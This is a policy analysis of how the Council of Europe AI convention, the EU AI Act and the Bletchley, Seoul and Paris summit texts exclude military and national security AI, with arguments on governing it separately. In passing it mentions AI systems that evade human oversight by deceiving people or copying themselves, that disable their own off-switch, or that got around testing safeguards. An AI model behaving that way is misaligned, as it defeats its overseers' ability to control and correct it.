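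CINGO proposed that the AI convention either omit national security, leaving courts to weigh it under existing human rights treaties, or mention it only as a ground for limiting rights, subject to the usual tests. The committee's first draft had contained something close to the second option.

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that it removes no existing human rights protections. Paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that the AI convention is not meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations, and paragraph 32 states that existing ones continue to apply. Norway's intelligence service, for example, has to respect the European Convention on Human Rights whether or not Norway applies the AI convention to it. Someone the service had unlawfully watched could still bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights.

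CINGO anticipated this reply and pointed out that it does not work for countries outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed the AI convention, but the European Convention does not bind them. They do have other obligations, such as the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has similar tests for limiting rights. The United States has ratified that covenant, but not the other three treaties that paragraph 32 names. No international court can issue binding rulings on individual complaints under the covenant, so an American has much weaker means of enforcement than a Norwegian.

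### What a party avoids by using the exclusion

The reply is also incomplete for Europe. The AI convention creates no new rights, but it creates duties about how governments protect existing rights when they use AI. According to the European Commission's summary, governments must carry out repeated risk assessments, provide effective remedies for violations and procedural safeguards for people whom a system significantly affects, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban and have an independent body to oversee compliance. A party that uses the exclusion avoids all these duties for its national security AI.

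Suppose a security service uses AI to score airline passengers, and the system wrongly rates a journalist as dangerous. Border guards then question the journalist on every trip. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the journalist can ask a court whether this interference was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but must first suspect that a score exists. If the AI convention applied, the government would have to assess the system for such errors and maintain an independent body to check compliance, even if nobody complained. These duties are especially useful for secret systems, because the people affected are unlikely to discover the errors themselves.

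The European Convention on Human Rights may provide some of the same protection, since a court can hardly judge whether a measure was proportionate without information about how it worked. But litigants would have to establish this case by case.

The AI convention's duties are general, however, and parties have considerable freedom in how they meet them. They can rely on existing laws, and in some cases administrative guidance is enough. Applying the convention to intelligence services might require little change in a country where a strong parliamentary committee already oversees them. Countries with weak oversight would have more to do, and they also have more reason to use the exclusion.

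### "Exclusively" and "related to"

The AI Act and the convention differ most clearly in how close the connection to security or defence has to be.

| | AI Act | Convention, national security | Convention, defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is outside | AI systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | Activities "related to" protecting national security interests | "Matters relating to national defence" |
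| Effect | The Act does not apply | A party may choose not to apply the convention | The convention does not apply |
| Systems that also have civilian uses | The provider has duties under the Act; military and security uses stay exempt | Covered as far as they serve other purposes | No specific rule |
| Court | Court of Justice of the EU | None | None |

The convention's security exclusion is worded more broadly than the AI Act's. If a customs service uses AI to search freight records for smuggled cigarettes and sometimes finds weapons bound for a terrorist group, the AI Act would not exempt the system as a whole, because its purpose is not exclusively national security. Under the convention, a government could argue that all the searches are related to national security, but paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report keeps the search for cigarettes within the convention. If governments follow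 the Explanatory Report, the two exclusions produce similar results for mixed uses.

When the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention, it described the convention's scope, including the exclusions, as aligned with the Act's. It had a legal reason to stress the similarity, because the EU has exclusive power to conclude a treaty that largely overlaps with existing EU law.

### Signatures, ratifications and the EU's decision to join

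The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed it that day. The Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

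The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Only the EU has ratified. Stoyanova explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

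No EU country has signed individually. The EU will implement the convention through the AI Act, so Article 2(3) of the Act will in practice determine what is exempt in the EU. Because national security is a national responsibility, the EU cannot place its members' intelligence services under the convention. Only states that join individually, such as Norway or the United Kingdom, can use the option in Article 3(2) to include their own. The declarations from the EU, Norway and Ukraine recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database concern private companies and the territory where the convention will apply. None extends it to national security.

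## How the Bletchley and Seoul summits left out military AI

The words "military", "defence" and "weapon" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, although commentators often list it with the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention as a text that excludes military AI. The UK government had already left the subject out when it chose the risks that delegates would discuss.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirms on behalf of 28 countries and the EU that AI should be safe at every stage from design to use. It does not limit this to civilian AI. It also places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on actors that develop frontier AI, which would include a defence ministry that trained its own frontier model.

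Other passages suggest that the governments had civilian AI in mind. Their list of areas of daily life where AI is already used includes housing, transport, health and justice, but not defence. Their agenda for further work includes more transparency from "private actors", although an earlier passage encourages transparency from "all relevant actors". Governments could apply the declaration to their armies without contradicting the text, or cite the purpose of the summit as a reason not to.

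In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems complained that the Bletchley summit "did not cover defence", as Computer Weekly reported, and asked the government to apply the principles of its declaration to military AI. The government replied in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that these principles were "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's own ethical principles for AI. It promised to look at ways of applying them "more explicitly" when it next revised its policy. The response neither said that the declaration excluded defence nor treated it as a source of commitments for the armed forces.

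### The UK's choice of risks

The UK government described the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public that it last updated the day before the summit opened. Delegates would focus on two categories of risk from frontier AI and from a few narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. The first was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI to help with a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. The second was loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions.

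The document does not define "bad actor", and a hostile state could be one. But in explaining why the world needed this conversation, the government wrote of the need to combat "misuse of models by non-state actors". This phrase is outside the description of misuse and so does not strictly limit it, but it suggests that the organisers were thinking mainly of terrorists and criminals. The discussions seem to have had the same focus. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then a fellow at that Washington think tank, summarised the first topic as misuse "primarily among non-state actors".

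A state's own military use of AI is neither clearly misuse by a bad actor nor clearly a loss of control. For example, an air force might ask a frontier model to propose targets, and its officers might approve the proposals too quickly to check them. If the model mistook a bakery for an arms depot and civilians died, few governments would call this misuse by a bad actor, because the air force used the model as it intended. The model would not have escaped anyone's control either, since it made an ordinary mistake and the officers could have rejected its proposal.

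Of the two categories, loss of control more readily includes military AI because it depends on how a system behaves, whoever operates it. A military model that disabled its own off-switch would qualify, as would a company's model that did the same. The summit's scope therefore excluded most military use but still covered some risks that could arise in an army.

The government also named harms that it preferred to leave to other forums, including misinformation, bias and mass automation. It pointed to existing work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The list of harms also omits military AI, and the document does not mention the CCW talks, REAIM or any other discussions between governments about military AI.

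By the end of the summit the UK had made that connection. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded the military use of AI as "one further risk noted", although "not the main subject of discussion on either day", and added that the UK and other nations welcomed the first REAIM summit. Someone at Bletchley had evidently raised the subject, but the summary does not identify the speaker. The summary is also the UK's own account as chair, whereas all the countries present agreed to the declaration.

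### The Seoul texts of May 2024

Governments agreed on two main texts at the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex, the Statement of Intent, on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. All three documents are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

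The companies made their promises in a separate text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to it at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

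| Text | Military use | Whose misuse | Weapons or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scope document, October 2023 | No mention | "A bad actor"; "non-state actors" | Biological attacks and cyberattacks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No mention | Open | None, but concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | No mention | No mention of misuse | None |
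| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No mention | "Non-state actors", for chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | No mention | Open | None |

The ministers were the most specific, recognising that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. A reasonable explanation for leaving out states is that the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both cited in the same paragraph, already forbid their members to make such weapons. The paragraph also cites Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

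The wording still does not describe a government using a frontier model to break one of those conventions. The ministers did not mention nuclear weapons by name, and they cited human rights law but not international humanitarian law. The list of laws begins with "such as", so it does not exclude humanitarian law, but the omission is consistent with drafters who did not have armed forces in mind.

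The ministers' concern about loss of control applied regardless of who operated the model. They were concerned about systems able to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. As at Bletchley, this would include a military system that behaved this way.

In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in creating frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase with no counterpart in the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders used nearly the same words for the work of their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. This wording comes close to an exclusion by definition. The ministers' sentence does not cover a model that a defence laboratory builds in secret for its own forces, because that model is neither on sale nor public.

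However, a model that an army buys from a company is commercially available, and the same sentence covers the model's "use" without exempting any user. The AI Act, by contrast, would exempt the army's use. The phrase is also missing from the parts of the Ministerial Statement about promoting outside evaluations and identifying the point at which risks become severe, which refer to frontier models generally. The texts do not explain why the drafters chose the phrase. They may have chosen it partly to leave out secret military models, but it also leaves out models that companies use internally and have not released.

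The companies' commitments have no exemption for government customers. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how it does this. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. The assessment should consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and military use is foreseeable once a company has signed a contract with a defence ministry.

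But each company decides which severe risks its framework covers. A company could include biological weapons and cyberattacks, ignore its military customers, and still meet every requirement in the text.

The role of the "home government", the government of the country where a company is headquartered, complicates this further. Under the commitments, it can evaluate models, give input on the thresholds and receive details that the company withholds from the public. It may also be a customer. If its armed forces wanted a model close to one of the thresholds, the government could be advising the company on where to set that threshold. The commitments have no rule for such a conflict of interest. However, a home government that knows what its armed forces intend to do with a model may be better placed than anyone else to judge the risk.

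### Why the subject stayed off the agenda

The UK's scope document gives no reason for leaving out military AI. The available explanations come from a pre-summit forecast, later UK policy papers and inference.

The Labour MP Darren Jones argued in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that China should attend, but predicted that "the military aspect will be off the agenda" if it did. He made the prediction on 21 August 2023, two weeks before the government published the summit's objectives, and based it on the tensions between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. Without China, he expected some discussion of military AI but probably no conclusion. The deadlock in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which he said the UK had blocked at times, left little hope of global consensus.

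China attended and signed the declaration, and military AI stayed off the main agenda, as Jones had forecast. This does not prove that China's presence was the cause. Jones was an opposition MP writing before the event, and the point about arms manufacturing would have applied whether or not China attended.

Frank's analysis for CSIS provides some indirect support. Frank noticed that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to concern only non-state actors, while many specialists in Washington worried mostly about China. Frank suggested that the hosts had invited China in order to rise above strategic competition, and would have found an argument between rivals out of place. This inference about hacking would apply at least as strongly to weapons, but Frank did not make that argument.

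The Seoul texts offer a partial test of the explanation. China signed neither the declaration nor the Ministerial Statement, and both still leave out military AI. Leaders of the United States, several of its closest allies, Singapore and the EU signed the declaration, and they could have added the subject if China's signature had been the only obstacle. But the drafters were building on the Bletchley agenda and may have wanted to make it easy for China to join later.

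Governments may also have left out military AI because they already had other forums for discussing it. The UK's summary of the Bletchley summit referred to REAIM when it mentioned military AI. South Korea was due to host a REAIM summit in Seoul four months after the AI summit there, so it had a practical reason to keep the two agendas separate. This is also an inference, since the Seoul texts do not mention REAIM.

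In February 2024, the UK government told the Lords committee that the CCW group was the "most appropriate international forum" for autonomous weapons. The defence minister in the House of Lords, the Earl of Minto, repeated this in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Both statements came after the Bletchley summit, and because they concerned autonomous weapons, they do not explain why the summit should have left out other military uses of frontier models, such as planning and intelligence analysis.

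The government also had substantive reasons for not wanting to discuss weapons at its own summit. It held that humanitarian law already regulated military AI well enough. It declined even to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, because it feared that campaigners for a ban would use one as a starting point. In the April debate, Minto called the swift treaty the committee wanted "a gift to our adversaries". Some members of the House of Lords disagreed, and Parallel Parliament records one who hoped that weapon systems would be "part of the conversation at future summits".

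The explanation about existing forums has the best documentary support, because the UK itself made the connection on the last day of the summit. The explanation about China depends on a forecast and one analyst's reading of a related subject. Both could be true, since REAIM would have given the hosts a polite reason to avoid a topic likely to divide their guests.

### The International AI Safety Reports

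Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim edition, with contributions from 75 experts, appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The writers had full discretion over the content, so it was formally their decision whether to cover military AI.

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) expressly excludes military AI and gives a reason. The report covers only general-purpose AI, partly because time was short and partly because progress there was fastest. Its introduction gives military applications as an example of narrow AI, meaning systems trained for one task or a few similar ones. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as "a very small subset" of these applications and says that such topics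 "are covered in other fora and are outside the scope" of the report.

The exclusion covers only narrow AI. The report counts a system as general-purpose if its model is a specialised version of a general-purpose one, and it lists robotics and navigation models as examples of general-purpose AI. By these definitions, a drone that recognised targets with an adapted general-purpose model would not be narrow AI, and neither would a chatbot that helped officers draft battle plans. The exclusion does not clearly apply to either, yet none of the report's sections on risk is devoted to military use. The closest ones cover hacking and scientific research that people could misuse to make weapons.

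Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the focus of the second full edition of the series, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's passage on misuse and control to explain this focus. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

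The 2026 edition's scope page does not repeat the exclusion of autonomous weapons. None of the edition's eight sections on particular risks is about military use, but governments do appear as possible sources of harm. Bengio and colleagues list the use of AI tools in cyber operations by "state-associated groups" among the main developments of the previous year. This goes beyond the UK's 2023 scope document, which was concerned with non-state actors.

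The paper refers readers to other assessments for broader concerns, including the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which does not cover military use either.

### Paris, India and the Paris Call

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a general statement that China and India signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The full text, carried by the Canadian press-release service CNW (2025), has no military clause. The signatories called for a "global reflection" on AI that would include respect for international law, "including humanitarian law", which neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts mention. Since humanitarian law applies mainly in armed conflict, the reference makes little sense unless the signatories had some military use in mind. But it is one item in a long list, next to linguistic diversity and consumer protection, and it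 creates no commitment.

Paris also produced a separate text about weapons. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, a page by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, lists a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems among the outcomes. Romansky, an analyst at the centre, spoke on a panel about military AI at the event. Because France kept the subject out of the main statement, a government could sign that statement without taking any position on weapons.

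India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In a foreword to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety to inclusion, institutional readiness, and fair access to data and computing power, but did not mention armed forces. The foreword is evidence of the host's priorities, not a record of what delegates discussed. Governments again had a separate meeting for military AI, the third REAIM summit, which was also held that February.

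Frontier risks returned to the centre of attention in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens by referring to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The UK had chosen the same risks, loss of control and hacking, for the Bletchley summit in 2023.

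The French presidency published the most recent text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November 2026. The version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They include the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. The commitments are voluntary, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

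The Paris Call has no military clause, and the main risks it identifies are again misuse and loss of control. But it describes misuse more broadly than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats without specifying non-state actors. Unlike the corresponding sentence in the Seoul statement, this wording would include a government that used a frontier model to develop a nerve agent.

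Some of the promises would nevertheless be hard to apply to armed forces. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations "within their control". If a defence ministry runs its own copy of a model on a closed network, the developer may be unable to stop it, and the promise would not cover that copy. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations. Defence ministries usually treat the weaknesses of their own systems as secret, so they could take part in the testing while publishing very little about the models their forces use.

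## The case for governing military AI separately

Supporters of separation think civilian AI rules are right to exclude armed forces and intelligence services. They argue that civilian regulators have no authority over defence, that the use of armed force already has its own law, that secrecy makes outside audits unworkable, and that armed forces already follow demanding rules of their own. Some of these arguments would justify exempting every national security use of AI, while others would justify exempting only combat. They generally support exempting a model's use more strongly than its development.

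### Authority over defence

An international body can regulate only what its member states have authorised. Member states have not authorised the EU to regulate national security or the Council of Europe to regulate national defence. On this argument, the quality of a civilian rule doesn't matter, because the body that wrote it had no power to apply it to an army.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that "constitutional and sovereignty constraints prevent centralized oversight" of military AI in Europe (Besliu, 2026, *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*). The European Commission also describes its role narrowly. Its European Defence Fund pays for military AI projects, but a spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". No EU institution has the authority to track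 the resulting systems once a project ends.

*Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) calls the case for purely national governance "increasingly feeble". Military AI has effects across borders, and the defence fund shows that member states can coordinate on defence when they want to. These are good reasons for governments to agree on common rules, but they do not give the EU a power that its treaties withhold.

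Torregrosa Basco (2026) gives a more legal reply in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders. Torregrosa Basco concedes that a full EU law on military AI would probably require a treaty change. But the EU can already legislate on research, trade and the internal market, so it could arguably regulate how companies develop military AI and bring it to market, though not how armies use it. Governments might answer that restricting what companies may sell to an army in practice restricts what the army may use.

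That answer is weaker for another of Torregrosa Basco's proposals, attaching conditions to defence fund grants, because a company can refuse the money. The 2021 EU regulation that set up the fund already does this in one case, by denying grants for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people.

The argument from authority therefore covers intelligence work as well as combat, but it is much stronger for the use of AI than for its development. It also has no bearing on what national governments should do, because they have authority over both civilian and military AI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new policy for AI in US national security systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), that policy should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other federal AI systems, "to the extent appropriate",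 even though the memorandum's main aim is to speed up military adoption of AI.

### A separate law for armed force

Civilian product law assumes that a good product does not hurt people, but a weapon that works as intended may kill them. Humanitarian law therefore applies different tests. It forbids attacks on civilians, for example, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act uses this reasoning to justify the defence exclusion.

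The civilian duty to test for bias can fit military systems badly. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to use data that represents the people the system will affect. A recruitment tool, for example, should give equally qualified candidates similar scores whatever their sex or ethnic origin. An army, however, might train a system to recognise enemy soldiers by their uniforms, weapons and movements. That system is meant to treat people differently according to which side they fight for, which is lawful in war. Its training images may come from one front and from classified sources. Besliu notes that classified or operationally biased data would violate the civilian requirements for representative and well-documented data.

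The civilian method of testing is still useful to an army, although the standard for passing has to be different. If the system mistook farmers from one ethnic group for fighters more often than it mistook other farmers, soldiers relying on it could attack civilians. The army would need to measure error rates for different groups to comply with humanitarian law, even if no discrimination law applied. NATO's principles for military AI also include reducing unintended bias.

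This argument supports an exclusion for combat, but not for all national security work. In peacetime, constitutional and privacy law must limit what an intelligence service does, and campaigners doubt that it is enough. The Trump memorandum, which covers intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The US privacy group EPIC responded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties and privacy law.

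The argument is also a weak reason to exempt the training of a general-purpose model. Humanitarian law requires governments to review new weapons during development, but a company training a model that can write software and summarise reports has not yet made a weapon.

### Secrecy

Auditors need to see a system's data, test results and known failures, and some civilian rules also require companies to publish information. An enemy could exploit this information. If it learned that a drone's software failed to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting, it could use that netting to hide its own vehicles.

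The US Defense Department applies this reasoning even to the question of which weapons it has reviewed. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the policy, said "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject in June 2026.

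Public registration is the civilian duty that conflicts most obviously with secrecy. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems in sensitive areas have to enter them in an EU database. If a targeting system were listed there, other countries would learn that it existed and what it was for. But Article 49 already puts police and border agencies' systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Governments could in principle do the same for military systems, so secrecy is a good reason not to publish the entries but a weaker one for having no register.

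US law also separates oversight from publication. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the reporting duties Congress has added through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The defence department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. When it waives its review rules for a weapon, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days that describes the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. Sensitive details can go in a classified annex.

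Committee members read reports but do not test software, so Congress can't replace a technical auditor. The law also doesn't require anyone to publish the notices. Still, people outside the armed forces can evidently check some of this work without giving secrets to an enemy.

Secrecy also makes military systems harder to regulate when they move into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that regulators who first see a system at that point cannot fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. A confidential audit during development would leave regulators a record.

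The secrecy argument applies at least as strongly to intelligence work as to combat, because people who know how a service is watching them can evade surveillance. It is less convincing for the development of commercial models, because a company can publish safety tests of a model it sells to the public without revealing how an army uses it. Tests of a version trained on classified data, however, might reveal sensitive information.

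### The rules already in place

Gambula argues that military AI already has some governance. Defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that Gambula calls "de facto mandatory". A defence ministry will not normally buy equipment that fails its standards, so contractors have to meet them even where no statute requires it.

The weakness is that the customer can change or drop the requirements. For EU-funded projects, Gambula points to shared frameworks, such as a European reference system for defence standards, but says national authorities choose whether to adopt them. That system is also mainly meant to make equipment work together, not to protect the people an army uses it on. Three other sets of rules deal more directly with the use of force.

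| Rules | Legal force | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on states that have joined the treaty | The treaty text; states need not publish their findings |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binding within the Defense Department, which can change or waive it | The directive; decisions on particular weapons usually stay secret |
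| NATO's principles of responsible use | Political commitment | The principles; no duty to publish how members apply them |

**Weapons reviews.** Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, has more than 170 states parties. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the treaty, although the United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

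Article 36 suits missiles better than general-purpose models. Software that selects targets is arguably a means of warfare, but a chatbot that drafts supply orders almost certainly isn't. Frequent updates also make legal reviews harder, and Article 36 does not specify how much a system must change before a state has to review it again. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX described a similar problem with civilian requirements, telling Besliu that constantly changing military systems would need ongoing monitoring to ensure compliance.

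The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, updated a 2012 policy and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

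Basumallik and colleagues explain that three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and that a slightly different group of three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these steps for an "urgent military need".

The directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. When it was released, Horowitz stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

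Much depends on the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Leaving the phrase vague is reasonable for a rule that covers both ship defences and drones, but it makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge.

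The directive's categories are also open to interpretation. A weapon that engages only a specific group of targets chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and generally does not need the senior approvals. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones could then search for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

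Trump's memorandum gave the department 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive, with annual reviews afterwards. This schedule could help the rules keep pace with the technology, but it also shows how easily the executive can rewrite them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", according to Basumallik and colleagues.

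A Senate committee has proposed to put the review process into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a central record of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version was less specific. The Senate draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

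NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. They are broader than the US directive because they apply to military AI generally, including planning and intelligence tools. But a member that ignored them would face political criticism at most.

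These rules support Gambula's point that military AI is not ungoverned, and they are strongest for weapons. They are a poor reason to exempt all national security use, because an intelligence service that builds a surveillance tool does not need a weapons review. It is also unclear whether they cover targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and updating the definition of autonomous weapons to include it.

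Rules for the models themselves are at an earlier stage. Congress has given the Defense Department until June 2027 to create a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and that the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. A model that only a few dozen officers used to plan strikes could therefore be exempt from the required assessment.

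## The case that separation leaves serious risks uncovered

Critics of separation mostly accept that armed forces already follow some rules, but they argue that the civilian and military rules together leave serious risks uncovered. They say that some subjects fall under neither set of rules, that military systems can reach civilian life without the checks civilian developers face, and that the rules on frontier AI do not cover governments as users. These claims rest on different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

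### Subjects that neither track takes up

Civilian AI turned into a weapon is the clearest example of a risk that separation leaves uncovered. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that diplomats largely kept this subject out of the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, because military uses were beyond their scope. Delegates to the CCW talks and the REAIM summits concentrated on the development of AI in the military domain.

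The Chinese company DJI, for instance, leads the market in commercial drones, which increasingly come with software for navigation and tracking people. DJI opposes any combat use of its products, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale, especially in Ukraine. The drones that do harm in military use were still civilian products when their designers made the choices that matter.

People have long used ordinary products for violence. Boulanin and colleagues mention machetes and the Toyota pick-up trucks favoured by the terrorist group ISIS, but they think AI differs because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets one attacker do much more, and may create new ways to cause harm. In one case Anthropic reported in August 2025, criminals had its model Claude choose which data to steal, set the ransoms and write the threatening notes.

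The study, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on desk research and on events its authors organised between 2022 and 2025. These included seven dialogues with mixed groups, six closed-door roundtables with companies, four roundtables with professors and five workshops for graduate students. More than 200 experts contributed to the project. The EU funded it and SIPRI ran it with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the conclusions are the authors' own.

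Events like these are a good way to learn what practitioners worry about and how they work. Smaller companies, for example, commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. But the participants were not a representative sample, and their views are not evidence of how often people weaponise civilian AI or how much harm another forum would have prevented. The point about the Global Digital Compact doesn't depend on the participants' views, because it is about what was on the diplomats' agenda.

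Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that civilian models inside military systems are also poorly covered. They warn that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that commanders may defer to faulty planning advice from AI. They find no binding standards for how armed forces design, validate or deploy such systems. That claim is too broad if it includes legal reviews of weapons, which most states must conduct, but those reviews do not set a technical standard that a system has to meet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function and helps decide on lethal force, even if it only advises a human.

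Researchers who study civilian AI governance often leave out military use as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose co-leads work at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, calls military applications "an important part" of AI safety governance but excludes them from its assessment of how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks.

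An apparent gap may nevertheless be covered by an unpublished rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) omits defence partly because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists. This weakens the critics' claim, but defenders of separation can't cite rules they can't see as evidence either.

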